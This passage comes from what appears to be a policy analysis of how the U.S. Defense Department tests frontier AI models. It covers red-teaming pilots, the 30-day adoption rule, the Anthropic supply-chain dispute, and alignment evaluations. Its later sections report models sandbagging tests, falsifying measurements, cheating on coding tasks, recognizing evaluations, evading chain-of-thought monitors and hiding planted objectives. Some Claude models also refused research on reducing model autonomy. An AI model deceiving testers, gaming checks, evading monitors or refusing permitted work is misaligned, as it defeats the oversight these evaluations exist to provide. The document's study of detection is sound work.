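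The qualitative feedback could make this problem worse. Commanders may well give high ratings to a summary that omits their mistakes, so a framework that added those ratings to the score would reward the model for the disposition that testers should be trying to detect.

#### Red-teaming in military medicine

The CDAO also tried crowdsourcing attacks on models. The first round, in the spring of 2024, offered a financial bounty. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence conducted the second, which focused on military medicine. According to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, a reprint of DoD's announcement, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military's medical organizations compared three popular language models for two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported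 more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

That is about four findings per participant, but the public figures don't include how many conversations the participants held. If they held 10,000, they found a problem in about 8 percent of them, and if they held 100,000, in under 1 percent. It is also unclear how serious the findings were or how they were distributed among the three models.

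Clinicians were a good choice of testers because they know what a correct answer looks like and can catch errors that a general red team would miss. If one of the chatbots had learned that patients prefer reassuring answers and so played down their symptoms, a doctor who described chest pain and got a soothing reply would notice and report it, even without knowing why the model replied that way.

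Identifying the disposition behind such replies would require grouping the findings by model and by direction of error. Suppose 240 of the 800 findings were cases in which one model misjudged how serious a condition was, and it was too reassuring in 200 of them. If the other two models erred about equally often in both directions, the first model would deserve an investigation. But a red team that treats each finding as a separate vulnerability would probably report 240 items for someone to fix one by one. A bounty that pays per finding might encourage this.

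Crowdsourced testing is less useful against a model that hides its behavior. Participants trying to break a chatbot often write strange requests that real patients never would, so the model might recognize that it is being tested.

DoD expected the exercise to produce benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). Reusing the findings saves work, but a benchmark made from them only checks for faults already found. Laboratories that obtained the datasets could also train their models to pass the benchmark.

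### From 90-day pilots to GenAI.mil

The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell succeeded the task force. The CDAO set it up with the Defense Innovation Unit, a DoD office that brings commercial technology into the military. Plumb's stated reason for the change was that the task force had made enough progress for DoD to move to "actual execution", as quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*.

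The cell started with about $100 million. MeriTalk reports that $40 million was for new and emerging companies, $35 million for pilots of frontier AI, $20 million for computing power and a development sandbox, and $5 million for quick experiments with users. None of the money was set aside solely for testing, though the pilots and the sandbox were partly for testing. Two of the four pilots were in warfighting and two in administration, according to a DoD news item published by the 315th Airlift Wing. DoD planned to run them in 90-day increments.

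Plumb declined to say when any of the technology would be ready, because that depended on how it performed in tests. DefenseScoop reported that she explained DoD's standard for generative AI with three questions. The last, "And do they not do things you don't want them to do?", is close to asking whether a model is misaligned. Her method was to use the toolkit, test the technology, and "rinse and repeat" until it was reliable enough for the particular use.

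Repeating the cycle works well for ordinary faults. If a model garbles grid references, the team can fix the problem and test again. With a misaligned model, a fix might remove only the behavior that the test detects. Suppose testers catch the planning model moving an aim point away from a school and adjust it until it stops doing so on their test plans. They may have corrected its preference or only taught it which kinds of plan people check. The model would pass those tests either way, so the team would need to test it on new plans that weren't used in the correction.

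#### A platform with two million users

DoD has since gone far beyond pilots. According to MeriTalk, Cameron Stanley, who now runs the CDAO, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for frontier AI. He estimated that about 80,000 people in the department used AI before the platform. Stanley also said that DoD was integrating the laboratories' models into work on contracting, intelligence, logistics and warfighting.

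This many users could help find rare misbehavior. If each of the 2 million users sent five requests a week, the platform would handle 10 million, and a trigger that appears once in 100,000 requests would come up about 100 times a week. But most people who get an odd answer probably just ask again, so the platform can serve as a monitoring system only if users can easily report odd answers and someone reads the reports. A new model with a bad disposition could also reach all 2 million users very quickly.

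#### From one vendor to eight

DoD increased the number of frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight on May 1, 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic. Kane and Chaudhry object that it did not add evaluation infrastructure, staff or legal capacity to match.

The extra work could be considerable. If each of the eight vendors released a new model every four months, DoD would receive 24 a year, or one about every 15 days. If each took 30 days to test, testers would always be working on about two models at once. The number could be lower, since some vendors may supply models less often or resell one another's.

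Having more vendors also helps safety. Testers can run differential tests between laboratories' models on classified networks, and a suspicious model is easier to reject because seven other companies are ready to supply a replacement.

### How much testing fits in 30 days

Kane and Chaudhry point out that DoD's January 2026 strategy left how to meet the 30-day deadline to future guidance, and that the June presidential memorandum repeated the one-month mandate. According to GAO, the strategy also directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect its missions. These measurements would be useful, but they would reveal little about a model's goals.

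Some kinds of testing fit easily into a month, and others don't fit at all. The judgments in this table are rough, except for the 90-day increments and DOT&E's deadline for test plans:

| Kind of test | Does it fit? | What it could show about a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | Yes, in hours or days | Lopsided errors, if testers look for them |
| Replaying old requests through the new model | Yes, if DoD has kept the requests | Changes in behavior on real work |
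| Red-teaming by a few hundred specialists | Probably, if DoD recruits them in advance | Visible bad answers, and patterns among them |
| Planting flawed plans among the model's own | Probably, in one command | Nothing about the model, but how much its reviewers would miss |
| One 90-day pilot | No | Behavior with real users over time |
| Full operational test under DOT&E oversight | No, since the plan is normally due 30 days before the test starts | Behavior in realistic missions |

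DoD could test a new model by giving it thousands of requests that staff sent to the previous one and comparing the answers. This method deserves more attention than it seems to get. Because the requests are real, they contain few clues that the model is being tested. If the two models gave different locations for batteries near schools much more often than for batteries elsewhere, testers would know to examine those answers.

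Like differential testing, the method fails if both models have the same disposition. It also works poorly for tasks with many steps, because the new model's first action changes what it should see next. Lawyers and security officials would also have to agree to let the requests be reused.

#### The case for speed

The department's case for the 30-day rule is partly about competition with China. On September 23, Stanley rejected calls to slow AI development, including one from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", though he granted that integrating any technology carries risks. Those calls were about how fast laboratories develop models, so his remarks support the rule only indirectly. DoD could keep up with China in building AI and still take 60 days to test each model.

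A better argument for the rule comes from the task force's findings. If each new generation of models invents fewer facts, making troops wait for it leaves them with a less accurate one. Staff who can't get a good model on DoD's networks may turn to a public chatbot and leak sensitive text. The task force also thought that pilots were the way to learn what these models can and can't do, so a long delay in using a model postpones that learning. These points are persuasive for routine office work but weaker for misalignment, because a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have better goals, and DoD will learn about bad goals from pilots only if somebody looks for them.

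#### The case against the deadline

Kane and Chaudhry think DoD was right to remove many of the old barriers to rapid adoption, but that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models hallucinated in about 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model and task. Current models may do better. Their more lasting concern is automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine. A model that produces fluent recommendations with exact coordinates encourages that deference, and operators would learn from thorough testing when to resist it.

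They also argue that the deadline defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then work around it. The planning model example suggests a different danger, that operators might trust the model completely because they can't see its failures.

Kane and Chaudhry add that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has said nothing about their status since. This suggests skipping tests wasn't enough to make the projects fast, though it doesn't prove the 30-day rule is a mistake.

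#### Adopting a model in stages

Thirty days is enough time for security checks, benchmarks and a replay of old requests if DoD is putting a model on GenAI.mil for summaries and emails, but it is far too short if the new model will replace the old one wherever it was in use, including in targeting. DoD could start with the limited use and open the model to strike planning only after a 90-day pilot and a closer look at the results. Laboratories could also give testers access before release, which would lengthen the testing without moving the deadline.

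Adopting models in stages works only if people don't use them early for tasks reserved for a later stage. An officer who can open GenAI.mil to write an email can also ask it to draft a strike plan, so DoD would have to block such requests or log them for someone to check.

Even a staged schedule would leave little time to use the evidence. If a laboratory releases a new model every four months, a 90-day pilot that starts on release day ends about a month before the next model arrives. Once that model arrived, DoD would have 30 days to adopt it, even though the pilot had not tested its dispositions.

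## Steerability and objectivity as official criteria for what a model pursues

NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, directs agencies to make frontier models available "without delay", but also to ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability comes closer to a criterion for what a model pursues than anything in DoD's testing manuals. But it describes what people could make a model do, so a model could meet the standard while pursuing a goal nobody had noticed.

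### The four definitions

The White House defined each property in a line or two. The table's last column applies the definitions to the planning model from the earlier examples, which had learned to write plans that reviewers approve.

| Property | Official definition: the ability to... | A plausible test | How the planning model would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Count failures over many trials | Well, if the graders know where the targets are |
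| Robustness | "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even unintended ones | Repeat the trials with garbled or unusual reports | Well, for the same reason |
| Steerability | "shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue a given set of objectives" | Change the objectives and see whether the plans change | Very well |
| Controllability | "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed" | Log what the model does and practice switching it off | Well, since the officer can switch it off but sees no reason to |

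Reliability and robustness concern how well a system works, and controllability concerns what people can do about a running system. Only the definition of steerability mentions objectives, and the words "internal behavior" suggest that a tester should look at more than the model's answers.

The definition still describes an ability to shape the model, which a laboratory can have without using. The laboratory could probably correct the planning model by training it on thousands of plans graded by people who know where the batteries are, which makes the model steerable today. But it remains misaligned because nobody knows that it needs the training. A certificate of steerability would therefore be accurate even though the model would still give the officer the warehouse plan.

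A misaligned model could even outperform a sound one in a demonstration of steerability. Suppose testers tell the planning model to give more weight to avoiding civilian harm, and the average distance from its aim points to the nearest home rises from 150 meters to 400. A sound model would change its plans to follow the new objective, but the planning model would change them because reviewers who ask for less civilian harm approve plans that seem to offer it. It could raise the average by moving an aim point from a battery beside a school to an empty warehouse. The testers would do better to use targets whose positions they know and check that the aim points still fall on them after the objective changes.

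The definition also leaves open who should be able to shape the model. For a commercial model, the laboratory has most of that ability. The memorandum bars companies from making unapproved changes, so the laboratory can still shape the model if DoD approves each change. But in practice DoD would need the laboratory's help to steer a model away from a bad goal, and in its dispute with Anthropic, DoD came to treat the laboratory's power to retrain its models as a risk.

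The wording "designed to be" weakens the standard further. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes the aim more strongly, as assuring that "fielded systems are robust, steerable, controllable", but the memorandum is the order agencies have to follow.

### What agencies have to test

The memorandum's testing clause is narrower than its standards. Agencies must use testing, evaluation, validation and verification, among other measures, to assure "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability". Reliability is the only one of the four properties on that list. The other items are ordinary goals for secure computer networks.

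An official who wanted to test steerability could rely on the general duty to assure all four properties. Reading "integrity" to cover a model's goals would be a stretch, because in computer security the word means that nobody has made unauthorized changes, and the planning model learned its habit during authorized training. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the White House told agencies to prioritize research on technologies that enable the four properties. The drafters may have known the methods weren't ready, or this may just be the usual call for more research.

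The definition of "AI incident response" has a similar gap. It covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including malfunctions and attacks. The planning model's performance hasn't degraded, because it has written plans this way since training. A lawyer could argue that a model's deliberately poor work counts as intentional degradation, since the definition leaves open whose intention matters. But an incident team that prepares for malfunctions and attacks will look for a fault or an intruder, and may close the case when it finds neither.

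#### The October deadline

Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that no office is responsible for assurance is fair for the pillar as a whole, though the memorandum assigns two documents. It required the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified networks, to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. It also required the Secretary, through the head of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Both documents were due within 120 days, by October 3.

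The test methods don't seem to have been published by late November, but the agencies may still have met the deadline. They only had to submit both documents to White House officials, who review them before publication, and the test methods may be classified.

The planned AI test range is even less certain. It was to be part of a plan for computing resources due on September 3, and it depends on funding from Congress. A range could be a good place to test models on realistic classified missions, but a model might learn to recognize the range.

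*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA is taking a key role in a new government program for testing models, but that its deputy director wouldn't say which companies participate. The program is voluntary, so a laboratory that expected an embarrassing result could stay out. In October, the NSA and other agencies published advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

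The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced, didn't focus on goals either. According to RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024), it directed the AI Safety Institute, a civilian government body, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The tests were for capabilities that might threaten national security, such as speeding up the development of chemical or biological weapons. They might have shown what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, but not whether the model had bad goals of its own.

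### Objectivity

DoD already judges models on ideological bias. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to stop the federal government from using models with what the White House fact sheet called "ideological biases or social agendas". DoD's January 2026 AI strategy made objectivity a primary criterion for buying models, and NSPM-11 bars national security agencies from using AI to "embed ideological bias".

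A politically slanted model may never give a plainly false answer. It might refuse jokes about one party slightly more often, or describe one side's policies more warmly, and each answer could be defensible by itself. An official who rejects the model does so because of a pattern across many answers, and does not have to find out what caused it.

The evidence that companies comply is weaker. The contract guidance described earlier requires models to be truth-seeking and neutral, but DoD enforces this by sending the company a written notice about a suspect output. Unless DoD also tests for bias before buying a model, it treats the model as compliant until someone complains about an output.

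Testing for political bias is fairly easy. Testers could write 200 pairs of requests that differ only in which party they concern, and count the refusals for each party. If the model refused 24 requests about one party and 6 about the other, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The same design would work for strike plans that differ only in whether there is a school near the target, as long as the testers know where each target is.

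But testers have to know which biases to look for. Political bias is an obvious one, and many people are eager to find it. A preference for plans that avoid legal review is much less obvious, and there are many other biases that nobody has thought of. A company that knows the test questions can also train its model to give balanced answers to them.

A model that has learned to please its users could do well on such a test without being truth-seeking. Suppose it agrees with conservative officers about tax policy and also with progressive ones. Its answers would look balanced across all users, so it would get an excellent neutrality score if the score were based on averages. Testers could catch this by asking the same question as different users, but they might not think to do so if they were only looking for a slant toward one party.

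DoD's strategy is stricter about ideology than about alignment in general. As quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, it treats "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly, much as Hegseth did in his speech. A program manager could reasonably conclude that a political slant is a reason to reject a model but that other unwanted dispositions are acceptable for the sake of speed.

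### The dispute with Anthropic

The same strategy required every DoD contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use of Claude but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and DoD's Chief Information Officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

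Anthropic's reasons for the limits were partly about how Claude behaves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes an email in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic's other objections were about values, including that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

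Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, gave most of the department's reasons in a memorandum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes three of them: Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses, it could "alter system guardrails and model weights", and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. All three reasons concern what the company did or could do, and none is a measurement of Claude's behavior.

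Michael did make a claim about the model on CNBC, where he said that DoD couldn't accept a company with "a different policy preference that is baked into the model", according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. He was referring to Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the values it wants the model to have. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he said these preferences could leave soldiers with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection".

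Testers could check this claim about a disposition. They could plant 100 flaws in body-armor designs and 100 in bicycle-helmet designs, then ask Claude and a rival model to find them. If Claude found 80 of the helmet flaws but only 50 of the armor flaws, while the rival found about 80 of each, Michael would have a strong case. His three reasons above include no such test. The California court's findings point mildly the other way. Apart from the talks over restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance, though that account comes from the company, and customer satisfaction doesn't show whether a model has hidden preferences. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using the version built for national security work, and Anthropic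 worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Before the dispute, DoD also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and approved Claude for work with sensitive unclassified data. These security checks covered the protection of information, so a model could pass all of them whatever its constitution contained.

#### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth used two different laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court.

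| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | Similar acts, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
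| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did DoD retaliate for protected speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them, couldn't see directly how DoD used the model, and had no backdoor into it once deployed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin described DoD's distrust of the company as the only factor unique to Anthropic. She objected to the penalties but said DoD was free to choose another vendor.

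The appeals court looked at training instead. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that, by its own admission, Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority counted that training as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch, but the majority reasoned that the company shapes each new version and that DoD can't keep using models "trapped in amber". The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", but held that the law depends on the company's actions, not its motives.

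The two findings are compatible. Anthropic couldn't remotely enforce the contract's ban on two uses, but a model's training might lead it to refuse a request by itself. The courts reached different results on the designations mostly because only the law in the California case requires a bad motive. The Associated Press reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that law.

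Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, and argued that Congress never meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". National Law Review raises a related concern that, under the majority's reading, an ordinary software company could be a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

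On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration urged the court to refuse on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on November 20, so for now DoD can keep Claude off its systems and out of its contractors' defense work.

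#### If nobody can see inside the model

The government's lawyers also cited the opacity of AI models in their argument. At a hearing in July, they called the models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Two of the appeals judges had been sympathetic in May, when Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

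This is close to what alignment researchers worry about. If DoD can't inspect a model's goals, it seems sensible to judge the people who trained it instead. A company that hides problems from its customers is more likely to ship a model with hidden problems.

But the argument applies equally to the eight vendors whose models DoD now runs on its classified networks. It singles out Anthropic only if DoD has a particular reason to distrust that company. Trust in a vendor is also poor evidence about goals the vendor doesn't know its model has. The laboratory behind the planning model could be loyal and honest and agree to every term DoD proposed, and its model would still put the aim point on the warehouse.

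### When a model refuses an order

The dispute was about a company's limits, but it raises the question of how DoD should treat a model that itself refuses an order. The definition of misalignment doesn't settle this, because a model trained to refuse a lawful order will conflict with its developer if it obeys and with its user if it refuses.

The case for treating a model's refusals as misalignment starts with accountability, because commanders answer to elected officials and companies don't. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it can be an operational risk even if the vendor has no intention of sabotage. A unit that learns mid-mission that its model won't plan a certain kind of strike has a serious problem,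 even if the developer's motives were good.

Others see refusal as a safeguard or as the developer's right. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective", so a model that declined to plan a massacre would not be defying the chain of command. A refusal can also stop a mistake that a tired operator would have approved. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* argues instead that the First Amendment protects the directions Anthropic instills in Claude as a form of expression. That argument would protect a company from punishment for its choices, but it wouldn't make the model more suitable for a given mission.

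Lawfulness alone is a difficult test for a model to apply. A model might refuse to plan a strike on a bridge full of civilian traffic because the request didn't mention the tanks due to cross it that night. An officer would know about the tanks and could ask a lawyer. The model has only the information in front of it, so it could refuse a lawful strike or help plan an unlawful one.

It matters more whether the refusal is open. If the laboratory discloses beforehand that its model won't plan certain strikes, the refusal is a limit on the product, like a radio's 30-kilometer range, and DoD can buy something else. An open refusal that nobody warned DoD about is a defect, but the officer at least knows at once that he needs another way to do the job. The worst case is a model that accepts the order and quietly does it badly. Suppose a model judged a lawful strike wrong and secretly moved the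 aim point to an empty warehouse. Neither Anthropic nor DoD would want that, however humane the model's reasons, and the officer would receive the same plan as from the model that only wanted approval.

Judge Henderson made a similar distinction for companies, between upfront restrictions and deceptive acts. According to Lawfare, the government could intervene through the documents in which laboratories set out their models' values, such as Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. DoD could use these documents without dictating their contents, by requiring each vendor to list in advance what its model will refuse and to train the model never to pretend to comply. Testers can easily check the first requirement by giving a model 1,000 lawful orders from past exercises and comparing its refusals with the list. The second is much harder to check because a model that pretends to comply doesn't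 produce a refusal to count.

So the disposition that DoD is most worried about is among the easiest to find, but pressure to remove it could make it harder to detect. A company afraid of losing its contracts might train its model until it stops refusing. The training might only teach the model to hide its reluctance, which a count of refusals wouldn't reveal. Testers who receive such a model should check how well it does the tasks that the previous version refused.

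## Goals and dispositions that current evaluation methods can detect

AI laboratories and a few independent groups can look for hidden dispositions that counting refusals would miss, such as pretending to comply. They stage situations in which misbehavior would benefit the model, read the reasoning that models write before answering, audit models for faults that weren't specified in advance, and examine models' internal computations. Each method detected problems in 2025 or 2026, but mostly faults that researchers had planted or misconduct that the model barely hid.

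### Behavioral tests

In a behavioral test, researchers give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cast OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models as research assistants inside an AI company and asked each to help monitor or change the behavior of an AI model. Another AI played the user and simulated the computer's responses. In some versions, the model to be monitored or changed was the assistant itself, so an assistant that wanted to keep its values had a reason to do the work badly.

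The team found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged them all false alarms. However, the two newest Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Opus 4.5, often refused research they described as inappropriate, such as work to reduce models' autonomy.

Souly and colleagues concede that a model might sabotage its work only when it was confident of not being caught, or only after some trigger. They also tested for only one kind of wrongdoing. A model that helps honestly with AI research may still move aim points, so DoD would need its own scenarios. The AISI design would suit these well. Testers could keep the battery, the intelligence reports and the officer's request the same, and change only whether lawyers will see the plan. If the aim points moved only when legal review was likely, the testers would have good evidence that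 the prospect of review was the cause.

A model's behavior also depends on its instructions. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests that the evaluation group Apollo Research ran in 2025, before GPT-5's release. The model sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements, broke explicit promises not to use certain tools, and deliberately did badly on a test to avoid losing capabilities. It did so less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Strongly worded goals in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, significantly affected how deceptive it was. A DoD team that tests a model with mild instructions may therefore learn little about how it behaves when a commander tells it to destroy the enemy's air defenses at any cost, so testers should use the instructions that units will use.

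A model's misconduct can also invalidate measurements of its performance. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, usually estimates a model's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test set as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

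| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | About 11.3 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | About 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. A scorer who checked only whether the answers were right would have rated the model about 24 times as capable as one who looked at how it got them. Scoring the truck-hunting drones only on results would overrate them in the same way.

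### Evaluation awareness

The earlier reliability calculation assumed a hypothetical model that recognizes 99 percent of tests. Researchers measure evaluation awareness in real models mainly by counting how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test, or by asking it to tell tests from real use.

At AISI, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 percent of cases when it answered directly and 36.3 percent when it reasoned first. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7 and 17.1 percent, respectively. Souly and colleagues then gave the models pairs of transcripts, one from AISI staff's real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one from a simulation of the same sort of work. The best model picked out the simulation 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognize, and every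 model the team tested this way rated them as more test-like than real work.

The simulation did this well because the team had copied Claude Code's tools and the pattern of its requests. Sonnet 4.5 judged the result less test-like than an ordinary automated test 74 percent of the time. But an unusual task can still make a model suspicious, even in a realistic environment. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the model gets the same tasks in real use, because it would be equally suspicious there. DoD is better placed than most testers to use such tasks, since it can take them from its own operations. For example, a request to plan a strike on an air-defense battery is routine for a model in a targeting office.

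When a model mentions being tested less often than an earlier one did, the drop is hard to interpret. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognize fewer tests, or it may recognize just as many and write about it less. METR reported "substantial situational awareness" in Sol at about the same time, which fits the second explanation better.

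The share of tests a model mentions is only a minimum for the share it recognizes, so a tester can't use it in the sampling calculation, which needs the actual share recognized.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Frontier models commonly write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers, or more often another AI, can read it for signs of deception or cheating. This is useful because the reasoning may reveal a motive. Suppose the planning model had written that lawyers would review a strike beside a school but not one on a warehouse. A reader would then know that the model hadn't just mixed up two grid references.

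The method depends on laboratories not penalizing models for what they write in their reasoning. A model punished for writing down a plan to cheat may keep cheating but stop writing about it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had not trained Sol this way.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast gives the control scores as 60.9 percent for Astra and 16.1 percent for Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor it.

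*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI tested Astra with and without an incentive to evade its monitors. With the incentive, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning.

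OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. But the number of flags depends both on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitors notice. As a hypothetical example, if monitors caught 80 percent of Sol's violations and 40 percent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. Some of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better on separate tests of whether it respects security boundaries. OpenAI concluded that the field needs audits that go beyond the chain of thought.

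Part of the worry concerns Astra's looped Transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times before writing each word and can therefore do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were more alarmed by the precedent than by the effect on Astra, because other companies could take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

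The change from Sol to Astra suggests that the 30-day rule is risky for DoD, because a monitor that catches most misconduct in one model may miss much of it in the next. Testers would have to validate the monitor again with every new release.

### Alignment audits

A behavioral test checks whether a model does a particular bad thing. Auditors start without knowing what is wrong with the model, if anything. Researchers measure how well auditors do by training models with hidden faults and challenging the auditors to find them.

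In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it earned rewards and to conceal that it did so. Three of four teams of auditors found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The result is encouraging, but the exercise is hard to repeat because auditors who have learned the answer can't usefully take part again.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger benchmark and used an AI as the auditor. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced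 56 models. The AI auditor questioned each model, tried one extra tool at a time, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| What the auditor had | Share of audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| A tool that has the model continue many passages of raw text | 58.0% |
| A tool that has the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
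| Summaries of transcripts from a standard automated behavioral test | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. For that group, the average success rate was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two points. Nobody knows which group a future misaligned model would most resemble.

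The tools worked very well in some cases, including a model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. It seemed normal to everyone else, and ordinary conversation rarely exposed the favoritism. When the auditor had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Following this clue, the auditor found the favoritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model that omits a commander's mistakes from summaries only when that commander is reading would have the same kind of disposition, and DoD auditors could try the same method.

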